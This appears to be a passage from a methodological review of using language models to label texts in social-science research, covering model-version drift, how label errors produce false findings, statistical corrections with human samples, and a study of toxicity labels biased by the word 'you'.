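*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) had a model propose new definitions based on cases where models disagreed, without showing it experts' labels. These definitions could make models agree more while moving the category away from what experts mean by it, so the study also tested versions that experts had checked. As a safeguard, *When F1 Is Not Enough* records errors that involve a judgement the original definition left open, but doesn't use them to revise the codebook. Researchers who settle such a question are deciding what to measure, so they should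 report the result as a new definition, not a correction.

### When the texts change

Even a fixed model with a fixed codebook can become less accurate as language and topics change. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) describes an early handwriting-recognition competition in which some systems had error rates below 1% on census workers' handwriting but did substantially worse on the official test, which used high-school students' handwriting. The paper finds that text on the web also changes a lot over time, so old test samples can be a poor guide to later performance.

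This matters most when researchers want to measure a trend. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) found that its models assigned some labels too often and others too rarely, and warned that this could distort changes between decades. It used 2,184 human-labelled passages to test ways of correcting the trend. (The next section explains how such corrections work.)

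Old texts don't always cause labeling problems. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), a study of how use of the English verb "consider" has changed, checked the model's errors by decade and found the 14 errors in one task spread over ten decades. That is too few errors to rule out a modest change in the error rate, but correcting them all would have moved the measured shares by at most 0.11 percentage points.

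When an archive keeps growing over many years, both the texts and the models available to label them change. *When the crowd speaks*, a European Central Bank working paper by Wagner and Metzler, uses ChatGPT 5.1 to label more than eight million Reddit posts about investing from 2015 to April 2026. Using one model avoids a break in the labels between model versions, but its error rates may differ between slang from 2015 and slang from 2026.

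Their index compares each day's sentiment with the previous year's average, so a slow change in the error rate has little effect. But if they switch to a different model, the index will at first compare new labels with a year of old ones. A model that labels more of the same posts positive would make investors look unusually optimistic for months.

### Context and prestige cues

Companies' reputations also change over time. If a model scores a statement higher when it comes from a prestigious source, a company's confidence scores could rise just because the company has become famous.

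*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, published in January 2026, examined tasks typical of business research, such as scoring founders' pitches and company documents. Results shifted by 12 to 85 percentage points when the researchers changed the wording of a concept, the framing of the context, the phrasing of the prompt or the model. The paper argues that a model may rely on surface features such as fluency or promotional language if it isn't given concrete descriptions of each score. It recommends testing several prompts and models and repeating each combination.

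Averaging the results would reduce random variation but would not remove a preference that all the models share. The elite-university advantage that Facchini measured appears to be such a preference. Founders from elite universities received more money for otherwise identical pitches in all 16 runs, across models from five providers.

As a precaution, researchers can forbid the model to use outside knowledge about the firm, its industry, the economy and the period, as *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) does in its prompt for scoring sentiment in earnings calls. To test whether the instruction works, they can replace company names and other prestige cues with neutral placeholders in a sample of texts and count how many scores change.

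### A false trend in an email archive

Suppose a company has ten years of email, with 10,000 messages each year, 10% of them truly urgent. An old model version labels the first five years. The provider then retires it, and a new version labels the rest. Both find 90% of urgent emails, but the false-positive rate is 2% for the old version and 5% for the new one.

The measured share for the first five years is 0.9 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 10.8%. For the last five it is 0.9 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 13.5%. Urgent email seems to have risen by a quarter, although its true share stayed at 10%. A straight line fitted to the ten yearly figures would rise by about 0.4 points a year.

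Ordinary checks could easily miss the problem because both versions have high accuracy, 97.2% for the old one and 94.5% for the new one. More data would not help. With 50,000 emails in each half, the margin of error for the difference is only about 0.4 points, so the false trend would be highly statistically significant.

| How the company labels the archive | Years 1–5 | Years 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
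| Old version, then new version | 10.8% | 13.5% |
| Old version throughout | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| New version throughout | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Each email assigned to a version at random | 12.15% | 12.15% |

The last three methods overstate the amount of urgent email but correctly show no trend. They work only if each version's error rates stay the same over the ten years. If later emails contain more marketing messages with "urgent" in the subject line, the old version's false-positive rate could rise from 2% to 5%, and using that version throughout would produce the same false trend.

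### Preventing and detecting drift

The simplest defence is to label the whole archive in one batch with one model version. If the job takes weeks, the archive should be processed in random order so that a model change partway through doesn't line up with the documents' dates. Researchers should request a dated version, because Timoneda and Vallejo Vera note that OpenAI silently updates the models behind names that include "latest".

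Models with downloadable weights are safer because the researcher can keep a copy even if the provider changes or retires the model. Hardware and software still affect some labels, so Timoneda and Vallejo Vera suggest judging a replication by whether its results fall within a margin set in advance, such as two standard deviations of the original average. The drawback of keeping an old model is that a newer one may label more accurately.

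If a new version is unavoidable, it should relabel some of the old texts. In the email example, the old version would flag about 108 of 1,000 emails from the first five years, and the new one would flag about 135. Even if the two versions made their mistakes independently, the margin of error for that difference of 27 would be about 17, so the company could detect the difference between versions without any human labels.

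It would need human labels to learn which version is more accurate. Rerunning a fixed set of human-labelled emails at every change of model or prompt would show this. With 500 non-urgent emails in the set, the old version would raise about 10 false alarms and the new one about 25. This difference of 3 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 2.3 points, so a much smaller set could miss it. Fang and colleagues recommend sampling the human-labelled texts from each period that the study will compare, so new periods need new texts.

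*HALLMARK* (2026), which tests how well models detect invented citations, includes a check of this kind. It ran two Anthropic models on the same items in May and September 2026, with the same model names, prompt, temperature and random seed. Argo's daily recalibration against GPT-4.1 would not detect drift in GPT-4.1's labels, because Argo would drift with them.

Researchers should store the model version, the prompt, the category names, the date and the model's unprocessed answers. The unprocessed answers let them check whether a sudden change came from the model or from their own parser. The category names should be stored because they can affect the labels even when the definitions stay the same. When *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* replaced its label names with neutral codes and kept the definitions word for word, kappa with the original labels was only 0.57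 for one set of categories and 0.55 for the other.

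## Thirty-seven social science tasks: how label errors change conclusions

The false trend in the email archive arose because two model versions had slightly different error rates. The same problem can arise whenever a model makes more mistakes on one group of texts than on another. Baumann and colleagues, whose review of 93 papers appears in the first section, measured how often such errors change a study's conclusions.

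The study used 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets that already had human labels. The texts included British party manifestos, politicians' tweets, Reddit jokes, survey answers, and essays in which eleven-year-olds in 1969 imagined their lives at 25. Eighteen models labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, and versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma that ranged in size from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters.

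The researchers then generated 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One was that Conservative manifestos contain a different share of economically right-wing sentences than Labour manifestos. Another was that tweets mentioning Trump differ from other tweets in how often they present content moderation as a problem. About half of the comparisons grouped texts by information that came with the dataset, such as party or gender, and the rest grouped them by keywords.

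Baumann and colleagues tested each hypothesis with the human labels and again with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. They counted a difference as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. They counted an error when the model labels led to a different conclusion from the human labels.

### Four kinds of wrong conclusion

A false finding (Type I error) is a significant difference that appears only with the model labels. A missed finding (Type II) is one that appears only with the human labels. With a wrong sign (Type S), both sets of labels show a significant difference, but in opposite directions. With a wrong size (Type M), the direction is right but the difference is too large or too small.

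A small difference in error rates between two groups can cause all four. Suppose a company compares the share of urgent email in its legal and sales departments, using 20,000 emails from each. A model finds 90% of the urgent emails in both departments. Its false-positive rate is 2% in legal and 5% in sales, perhaps because customers often write "urgent" in the subject line. In sales, 10% of emails are truly urgent and the model flags 13.5%. The result of the comparison then depends on the true share of urgent email in legal.

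| Truly urgent in legal | Flagged in legal | True difference from sales | Measured difference | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.8% | 0 | −2.7 points | False finding |
| 13% | 13.4% | +3 points | −0.1 points | Missed finding |
| 12% | 12.6% | +2 points | −0.9 points | Wrong sign |
| 20% | 19.6% | +10 points | +6.1 points | Wrong size |

Each measured difference has a margin of error of about 0.7 points, so even the −0.9 difference is statistically significant. Yet the labels are more than 94% accurate in both departments.

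Equal error rates do less harm. If recall and the false-positive rate are the same in both groups, then

measured difference = (recall − false-positive rate) × true difference

With a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the measured difference is 85% of the true one. Errors of this kind make a real difference easier to miss, but they don't reverse it or create one where none exists.

Baretti and colleagues used this reasoning to argue that false alarms made the effect of political pressure on interest rates look smaller. Their argument holds if the false alarms are unrelated to what markets did that day. It would fail if, for instance, the models were more likely to wrongly label an article as containing a call for lower rates when it also reported falling rates.

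*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes the same condition for a medical study in which a model labels whether patients' records show a harmful side effect. The model's error rate has to be the same for treated and untreated patients, and must not vary with time in hospital if the analysis includes it. Different models make different mistakes, so the estimated effect of the treatment also depends on which model labelled the records. Errors can also follow the structure of a conversation, as discussed in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) and the next section.

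### How often the conclusions were wrong

The table gives results for five of the 18 models, averaged over tasks and prompts. False findings are a share of the hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference. Missed findings and wrong signs are shares of the hypotheses for which the human labels did show a significant difference.

| Labels from | False findings | Missed findings | Wrong sign | Overall risk |
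|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 27% | 32% | 4% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random choice | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

Baumann and colleagues summarise these results by saying that the strongest models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses, and the smallest for half. But the overall risk is an average of two error rates, so it equals the share of wrong conclusions only in a field where half of the tested differences are real. GPT-4o's labels, for example, gave a wrong conclusion for 26% of the hypotheses without a difference and 36% of those with one (32% missed and 4% reversed), which averages to 31%.

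In such a field, about 32% of the significant results from GPT-4o's labels would be wrong, because there was no difference or the difference went the other way. This figure is more useful to readers of published studies, since researchers mostly publish significant results.

The smallest models, at 50%, did barely better than labels chosen at random, at 53%. Random labels rarely produce false findings because they rarely produce any findings. This also helps explain why larger models did not reduce false findings. The false-finding rate was 26% for both GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 1B, and between 26% and 33% for all 18 models. Larger models were better at detecting real differences, but they were about as likely as the smallest to report a difference that wasn't there.

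Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated difference was off by about 40% on average. Only 2.7% of the estimates came within 10% of the figure from the human labels. These labels would have been little help to researchers who need to know how much more often one party uses a certain argument, and not only whether it does.

The risk varied greatly by task. It was about 5% when the better models identified humour, but over 65% when some models judged political ideology or sorted texts into detailed frames. GPT-4o's risk was 7% for deciding whether a news article was relevant and 52% for a question about location in the 1969 essays.

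More accurate labels usually meant a lower risk, but there were exceptions. On one task with the essays, some labels had an F1 score of 0.93 and a risk of 50%. Baumann and colleagues used a weighted F1, in which common categories count for more. The score can therefore be high even when the labels are poor for a rare category that the hypothesis is about.

The alternative annotator test was not a reliable guide either. Baumann and colleagues applied it to the five tasks on which their human annotators had disagreed. On most of these tasks, models whose labels were closer to the annotators' were less likely to lead to wrong conclusions, but some models that passed the test still did. The test compares the number of disagreements, while a conclusion also depends on whether those disagreements are concentrated in one of the groups being compared.

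### Choosing the prompt that gives the desired result

The averages above apply when a researcher picks a reasonable model and prompt and accepts the result. A researcher who wants a particular result can try several combinations and report the one that gives it. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true difference, at least one combination produced a significant difference. When there was a true difference, at least one combination hid it for 98.1% of the hypotheses, and at least one reversed its direction for 68%.

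These figures partly reflect the number of attempts. Eighteen models with five prompts each make 90 combinations. If 90 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false finding, the chance of at least one false finding is 99%. So the 94.4% shows how easily a determined researcher can find a false result, but it is weak evidence of how often an honest researcher would find one.

Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered the figure to 69.7%. It fell to 59.0% when two prompts had to produce the same false finding with one of these models, and to 61.1% when two of these models had to produce the same false finding with one prompt. The same result from two good models is therefore weak evidence if the researchers could choose which two to report. Baumann and colleagues recommend reporting every combination tried and fixing the models, prompts and settings in advance.

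Researchers who preregister a study fix their choices by publishing a plan before they see the data. But they can still try prompts on an existing model in private and then preregister the one that gives the result they want. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose preregistering the whole procedure and running it on the first suitable model released afterwards, because nobody can tune a prompt to a model that isn't available yet.

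They tried this on two questions with known answers. One was what share of peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none. The other was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two consecutive days, which a model judged from what each person had eaten. This should be about half the time, because nobody had tried to change these people's diets.

They used 20 models and 11 set-ups, which differed in the prompt, temperature and batching. In 73.9% of cases for the peer reviews and 72.7% for the diets, a set-up that produced a false result on one model did not do so on the next model released. In a preregistered test in 2026, only one of the seven set-ups that had produced false results on the previous model did so again on the new one, Grok 4.20.

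The diet figure is less impressive than it looks because the threshold for a false result was low. Thomas and colleagues counted one whenever the second day came out lower in at least 53 of 100 pairs. Tossing a coin for each pair would reach that threshold about 31% of the time, so a false result produced by chance would fail to repeat 69% of the time even with the same model. They chose this threshold to catch small shifts and also tested others. Their proposal doesn't make an honest analysis more accurate, since the next model may have its own biases.

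### What predicted the errors

Baumann and colleagues fitted a regression to their 1.4 million test results to find out when wrong conclusions were most likely. The table shows each factor's share of the variation the regression explained.

| Factor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Whether the original analysis found a significant difference | 56.6% |
| Task | 20.8% |
| Distance from the significance threshold | 10.2% |
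| F1 score | 7.7% |
| Model | 2.5% |
| Examples in the prompt | 0.1% |
| Detailed or brief prompt | 0.01% |

The remaining 2% came from combinations of these factors. The first row fits the finding that models missed real differences more often than they produced false ones.

Closeness to the 0.05 significance threshold mattered about a hundred times as much as whether the prompt included examples, and about a thousand times as much as whether it was detailed or brief. When the p-value from the human labels was only slightly above 0.05, model labels produced a false finding nearly 70% of the time. Some of this is unavoidable, because a result that just misses the threshold needs only a few changed labels to cross it. Researchers who use model labels can't see the human p-value, but errors were also most common when the p-value from the model labels was near 0.05, so they can treat such a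 result as a warning. A result with a very small p-value could still be wrong, because consistent labeling errors can produce a large false difference.

The regression compared prompts at the same F1 score, so its result for prompts leaves out any benefit a better prompt had through more accurate labels. Elsewhere in the study, the best and worst prompts for a task differed by more than 10 points of F1 on average. The regression also explained only 15% of the variation in whether a conclusion was right.

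### How much weight the study can bear

Counting a conclusion as wrong whenever the model and human labels give p-values on opposite sides of the significance threshold exaggerates some errors. If the model labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the human labels give 0.06, the result counts as a false finding, even though the two estimates may be almost the same. Baumann and colleagues therefore tested whether the two estimates differed significantly. For GPT-4o, they did in 61% of the wrong conclusions but in only 45% of the false findings.

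The study also treated the human labels as free of errors. To make this more plausible, the researchers removed texts on which annotators disagreed. That left the clearer texts, so the risk in an ordinary dataset could be higher. In at least a dozen tasks, each text had only one human label, so checking for disagreement could not reveal mistakes. In some of the conclusions counted as errors, the model may have been right.

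Removing disputed texts also weakens the evidence for one of the study's more surprising results, that the risk was unrelated to how well human annotators agreed. The removal made agreement perfect in most of the tasks where it could be measured, and the other five are too few to show much.

Many of the datasets were small. One had 150 tweets, another had 311, and a third had 489 essays. In datasets of this size, real differences are often close to the threshold for statistical significance even with perfect labels. Researchers with 50,000 texts would miss fewer real differences, but they would have more false findings if the model's error rates differed between groups, because a larger dataset makes a small bias statistically significant.

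GPT-4o, which had the lowest risk in the study, came out in 2024, and current models label many texts more accurately. Using them should lead to fewer missed findings, but it is less clear that it would lead to fewer false ones, which were as common with the study's largest models as with its smallest. Thomas and colleagues' experiments show that models from 2026 can still produce false results under some prompts. The 31% is best read as a rough figure for good models of 2024 and 2025 used without any correction.

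### Correcting an estimate with a random human sample

Researchers can reduce the effect of label errors on their conclusions, without a better model, by having people label a random sample of the texts. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, argue that economists who measure something with model labels need such a sample to draw valid conclusions. Researchers can use the sample to estimate the error in the model's total and subtract it.

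Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) call this approach *Prediction-Powered Inference*. For estimating a simple share, it is the same as the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians have long used. Suppose a model flags 30% of 10,000 emails as urgent. People check 500 random emails without seeing the model's labels, and find 40 false positives and 10 urgent emails that the model missed. The model therefore flagged 30 more emails than were actually urgent, or 6% of the sample.

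corrected share = 30% − (40 − 10) / 500 = 24%

The formula from the first section, which uses recall and the false-positive rate, gives the same answer. The advantage of the new form is that its margin of error is easy to calculate. Give each checked email an error of 1 for a false positive, −1 for a miss and 0 if the model was right. Then

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the errors / emails checked + variance of the model's labels / all emails)

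The variance of the errors is 50/500 − 0.06² = 0.0964, and the variance of the model's labels is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The margin is therefore

1.96 × √(0.0964 / 500 + 0.21 / 10,000) = 2.9 percentage points

The company could also ignore the model and use only the 500 human labels. If 120 of them are "urgent", the estimate is again 24%, but the margin is 1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 / 500), or 3.7 points. People would have to label about 850 emails to reach 2.9 points this way. Adding the model's labels therefore reduces the margin as much as adding about 350 human labels would, which is useful but far less than you might expect from the number of emails the model labeled.

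The corrected interval is valid however bad the model is, but a bad model makes it wide. If people had found 60 false positives and 40 misses, the margin would be 4.0 points with the model and 3.8 without it. Rare categories are the hardest case. When 2% of emails are urgent, a model that is 97% accurate makes the estimate less precise than human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids most of this loss by choosing how much weight to give the model's labels. If they add nothing useful, the weight falls towards zero and the result is close to the human-only estimate.

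### Correcting a comparison between groups

Design-based supervised learning extends the idea to regressions, and most of the studies in Baumann and colleagues' review would need that extension. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced the method for social scientists.

The method gives every text a corrected value:

corrected value = model's label + (human label − model's label) / chance of being checked

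The second term applies only to the checked texts. In the email example, each email had a 1 in 20 chance of being checked (500 out of 10,000), so each error the checkers found stands for 20 in the whole collection.

| Emails | Number | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|
| Not checked | 9,500 | The model's label, 0 or 1 |
| Checked, model right | 450 | The model's label, 0 or 1 |
| Checked, false positive | 40 | 1 − 20 = −19 |
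| Checked, missed | 10 | 0 + 20 = 20 |

The model's labels add up to 3,000. Subtracting 800 for the false positives and adding 200 for the misses gives 2,400, or 24% of the emails. A value of −19 isn't meaningful for a single email, but the values are right on average, so a researcher can use them in a regression in place of the labels.

In practice, the method usually replaces the language model's raw label with a better guess from a small statistical model. Researchers train this second model on the checked texts to predict the human label from the language model's label and other information, such as the department. To avoid testing it on texts it was trained on, they divide the texts into, say, five parts and predict the labels in each part with a model trained on the other four.

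Suppose people check 1,000 random emails from each of the two departments in the false finding. They would find about 45 false positives and 10 misses in sales, and 18 false positives and 10 misses in legal. Correcting for these errors brings both shares to 10% and removes the false difference of 2.7 points. But the margin of error for the difference grows from 0.6 to 1.9 points. If legal had one point more urgent email than sales, the corrected analysis would probably miss it. The 2,000 human labels alone would give a margin of 2.6 points.

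The correction requires researchers to know each text's chance of being selected for checking, and that chance can't be zero. They can check more texts from a rare category, or more that are hard for the model to label, as long as they record the selection probabilities. They can't use the correction if they just check whichever texts look suspicious. Baretti and colleagues' stratified sample would meet these conditions for the events that reached the last step, but not for those that the models had discarded earlier.

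The basic prediction-powered method also assumes that nobody used the checked texts to write or select the prompt. Otherwise the checked texts will contain fewer label errors than the rest, and the correction will be too small. Fang and colleagues add that researchers should decide beforehand how accurate the labels need to be for the planned analysis. For a comparison between groups, this means planning how many texts to check in each group.

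### Twenty-one remedies and their price

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 remedies that used between 25 and 1,000 human labels. The remedies combined three choices. People could label random texts, texts on which the model reported low confidence, or texts that a separate program predicted the model would mislabel. Researchers could then analyse only the human labels, replace the model's labels for those texts with them, or use them in a statistical correction. If they used model labels, they could pick a model at random, use GPT-4o, or use the model that did best on the human-labelled texts.

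How the researchers used the human labels mattered most. Replacing some model labels with human ones hardly helped. False findings stayed between 30% and 38% because the remaining model labels still contained errors. Using only 100 human labels and no model labels reduced false findings to about 10%. A correction called confidence-driven inference, which also adjusts the weight given to the model's labels, reduced them to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. Design-based supervised learning also reduced them considerably. Choosing texts strategically rather than at random made little difference, and selecting the best model for each hypothesis lowered the overall risk by about four points compared with always using GPT-4o.

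The researchers present the first of these results as 100 human labels outperforming 100,000 model labels. That is true for false findings, but a test on 100 texts seldom finds anything. If 10% of one group and 20% of the other belong to a category, a comparison of 50 texts from each will miss the difference about 70% of the time. A low rate of false findings is valuable only if the method can still detect real differences, since random labels also kept false findings down to 8%.

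Here too, the corrections raised the rate of missed findings and wrong signs, by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model labels without correction. Baumann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. They recommend the corrections or human labels alone when a false discovery would do the most harm, and the uncorrected mix when missing a real difference would be worse, as in a replication study. The advice to use the uncorrected mix is hard to accept for anything beyond a first look at the data, because a replication that finds false differences about a third of the time can't confirm much.

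With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall risk fell to about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used a model. This figure excludes the smallest datasets because the researchers capped the human sample at 70% of the texts. The result is still surprising, because a well-tuned correction should do at least about as well as the human labels alone. One likely reason is that the researchers split tasks with many categories, up to 48 in one case, into separate yes/no questions. Most of those categories are rare, and a model's labels for rare categories can add more noise than information. Including weak models in the average would make this worse.

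### Keeping the model's probabilities

Some of the lost precision comes from storing only the chosen label. A model may label an email "urgent" whether it gives that label a probability of 95% or 60%. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for the probability of every category. They compared analyses that used these probabilities with analyses that used only the most probable category from the same answer.

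A small example shows why this could help. Suppose a model gives 100 emails a 95% probability of being urgent and another 100 a 60% probability, and both figures are accurate. Plain labels would mark all 200 as urgent, and 45 would be wrong, 40 of them in the second group. If the probabilities are used instead, they match the actual share of urgent emails in each group. The variance of the model's errors falls from 0.174 to 0.144, which makes the margin of error after correction about 9% narrower.

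Wang and Li used three datasets: news sentences labelled as factual or opinionated, social media comments labelled for hate speech, and reports of protests labelled by type. The analyses compared, for example, news outlets on the left and right with those in the centre. In each dataset, they revealed a few hundred human labels at random, estimated the differences, and measured how far the estimates were from those based on all the human labels. They repeated this 2,000 times.

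The probabilities gave better estimates than plain labels in five of nine combinations of model and dataset before correction, and in all nine after it. Switching to probabilities reduced the typical error by 3% to 21% with the simple prediction-powered correction and by 1% to 4% with design-based supervised learning. The gain is probably smaller with the second method because it already learns from the human sample how often each label is right.

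Using probabilities modestly reduced the number of human labels researchers needed to reach the same precision. They needed about 6% to 12% fewer for the news sentences, 7% to 11% fewer for the protests, and 0% to 6% fewer for the hate speech comments. But storing the probabilities takes almost no extra effort, and researchers can't recover them later from the model's labels alone.

In all nine combinations, correcting the model's labels using design-based supervised learning with probabilities gave better estimates than the same number of human labels alone, unlike in Baumann and colleagues' tests. These tests used newer models and fewer categories, and measured success by the size of the error rather than by whether a result crossed the significance threshold.

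On the protest reports, however, correction moved all three models' estimates further from the human ones. With plain labels, it raised the typical error from 3.4 to 4.0 percentage points to between 4.3 and 4.4. The models labelled these reports well enough that their bias was smaller than the random error that 450 human labels introduced. On the news sentences, correction reduced Qwen3-32B's error from 12.3 points to 11.5.

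A researcher can't tell which of these situations applies without human labels. Labeling more texts with the model doesn't reduce the bias of an uncorrected estimate, but adding human labels reduces the random error of a corrected one. The corrected intervals contained the human-label value 93% to 95% of the time, as they should. The correction can't fix mistakes in the human labels.

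## Toxic comments: a bias that agreement scores do not show

Since 2017, much of the research on hostility in online discussions has relied on Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It scores short texts from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as being rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people likely to leave a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. One of the best-known findings comes from *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, which used Perspective to label about 500 million comments from eight platforms and concluded that longer conversations are more toxic.

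Perspective closes at the end of 2026, and language models will probably take over much of its work. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Liang Yue and Eric Vance tested in October 2026 whether models would find the same patterns as people. They found that models tend to flag comments containing "you". With Claude Haiku 5.5, this bias was enough to make conversations seem to grow more toxic over time, although human labels showed no such rise.

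*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) compared Perspective's toxicity labels with human labels on 448,000 news comments. Perspective was 92% accurate, but it wrongly flagged comments as toxic more often if they disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. Comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic when Perspective's labels were used, but there was no detectable relationship with human labels. The paper also reviewed 48 studies that had used automatic classifiers. Of these, 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results for the classifier's errors.

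### How often "you" led to a flag

Yue and Vance used an archive from Civil Comments, a platform that hosted comment sections for news sites. Crowd workers had followed Perspective's guidelines to rate each comment as very toxic, toxic, hard to say or not toxic (*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, 2019). Yue and Vance rebuilt 270,967 threads containing 1.25 million comments, and counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters (usually four) chose one of the first two answers. By this standard, 7.6% were toxic. Given the same question, Haiku labeled 22.3% as toxic.

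The table shows how often each labeller flagged comments that the crowd considered non-toxic. "You" includes "your", "yourself" and contractions such as "you're". Detoxify is an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's data. Yue and Vance used it as a stand-in for Perspective because Perspective no longer accepts new users.

| Labeller | False-positive rate, no "you" | False-positive rate, four or more |
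|---|---|---|
| One crowd worker, compared with the others | 5.9% | 10.0% |
| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |

Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". The pattern held among comments of similar length, so it does not arise only because longer comments contain more "you"s and are more likely to include something offensive.

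This matters for measuring conversations because people say "you" more often deeper in a thread. Among comments the crowd considered non-toxic, the word appeared in 23% of those that opened a thread and 61% of those at least six replies down. Yue and Vance fitted a straight line to toxicity by reply depth. Toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points per level with the crowd's labels, but rose by 0.93 points per level with Haiku's, or almost five points by the fifth reply. Haiku's labels therefore added a false rise of 1.05 points per level, which disappeared when Yue and Vance compared only comments with the same number of "you"s.

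More data would not have helped. Yue and Vance drew samples of different sizes and tested each for a significant rise or fall. With 10,000 comments, Haiku's labels led to a different conclusion from the crowd's in 70% of samples. With 100,000, the conclusions differed in every sample, and in 48% of samples Haiku's labels showed a significant rise where the crowd's showed a significant fall.

### Rewriting the comments

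Comments that say "you" may also differ in other ways, for instance because the writer is arguing with someone. To test the effect of the word itself, Yue and Vance took all 24,116 comments containing "you" from a sample of 60,668 and used a program to replace the word with "they" or "them". The models then labelled both versions. This change cut Haiku's false rise from 1.23 to 0.40 points per level and Sonnet's from 1.43 to 0.38. When Yue and Vance compared comments only with others in the same thread, Haiku's false rise disappeared.

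The program sometimes produced odd sentences, such as "I bet them're wrong". As a check, Sonnet paraphrased 1,489 non-toxic replies twice, keeping "you" in one version and using the third person in the other. Haiku flagged 26.7% of the versions with "you" and 18.1% of those in the third person. Conversely, changing "they" to "you" in other non-toxic replies raised the share that Haiku flagged from 9.8% to 14.6%.

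These experiments are good evidence that the word "you" causes flags, but they don't show that every such flag is wrong. Haiku flagged "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child", which none of the raters had called toxic, and stopped flagging it when "you" became "they". Many people would call the original toxic too, and insulting someone to their face is arguably ruder than insulting someone who isn't there. Nobody rated the rewritten comments, so we don't know whether people would also have found them milder.

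### What the crowd could not see

The crowd rated each comment without seeing the one it replied to. If people become more hostile as an argument goes on, but in ways that are only apparent in context, the crowd would have missed a real increase in hostility.

Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, had new raters label 10,000 of these comments with the parent comment visible. Context can greatly change how a comment reads. "Keep the hell out" is harmless if someone has just asked for the title of a film. The share of raters who found a comment toxic went down for 24.3% of comments and up for 9.6%. Some of the change may come from using different raters, but the results don't suggest that the original raters had overlooked much hostility.

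Yue and Vance could place 9,903 of these comments in threads as replies. People who saw the parent comments labelled only 1.2% of these replies toxic, and toxicity still fell with depth, by 0.13 points per level. Haiku also saw the parent comments, but its labels showed toxicity rising by 1.92 points per level.

Other evidence is consistent with a small real rise in toxicity. Among comments the crowd considered non-toxic, the share that the platform had rejected rose by 0.25 points per level. Haiku's false positives rose by 1.02 points per level, so even if every rejected comment were toxic, the rise in rejections would explain only about a quarter of the rise in false positives.

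Showing the models the parent comment did not help, even though the parent makes clear that "you" just refers to the previous writer. Among replies, Haiku's false rise grew from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level, Sonnet's hardly changed, and Qwen2.5 7B, which had almost none without the parents, showed one of 0.72. Where the reply or its parent contained "you", replacing the word in both removed only 25% of Haiku's false rise and 48% of Sonnet's. With the parent visible, the models must also have been responding to something else about the exchange.

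Better instructions did not reduce the false rise either. When Yue and Vance told Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself, it flagged fewer comments overall, but the false rise grew from 1.24 to 1.50 points. The instruction must have removed more flags near the top of threads than further down. Letting Haiku reason before answering increased the false rise to 2.07 points.

### Other models and other forums

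Haiku flagged almost three times as many comments as the crowd did, which could by itself change a trend. So Yue and Vance also compared seven models with each flagging the same share of comments as the crowd. The two Claude models rated each comment from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted only the highest-rated comments as flagged. For the five open models, they used the probability the model gave to the two toxic answers instead of a rating.

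| Model | Kappa with the crowd | False positives with four or more "you"s, relative to none | False rise (points per level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.33 | 4.3 times | 0.49 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.31 | 5.1 times | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.30 | 5.0 times | 0.26 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.30 | 3.3 times | 0.18 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.26 | 3.6 times | −0.07 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.24 | 4.0 times | 0.23 |
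| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.21 | 3.3 times | 0.19 |

All seven models flagged comments containing "you" too often, and all but Gemma showed a false rise that is unlikely to be due to chance. Haiku's false rise was only a third as large as when it answered the raters' four-level question (1.19 points on the same comments), so a researcher who must use Haiku would do better to ask for ratings and match the human flag rate. The study included no commercial models from other companies.

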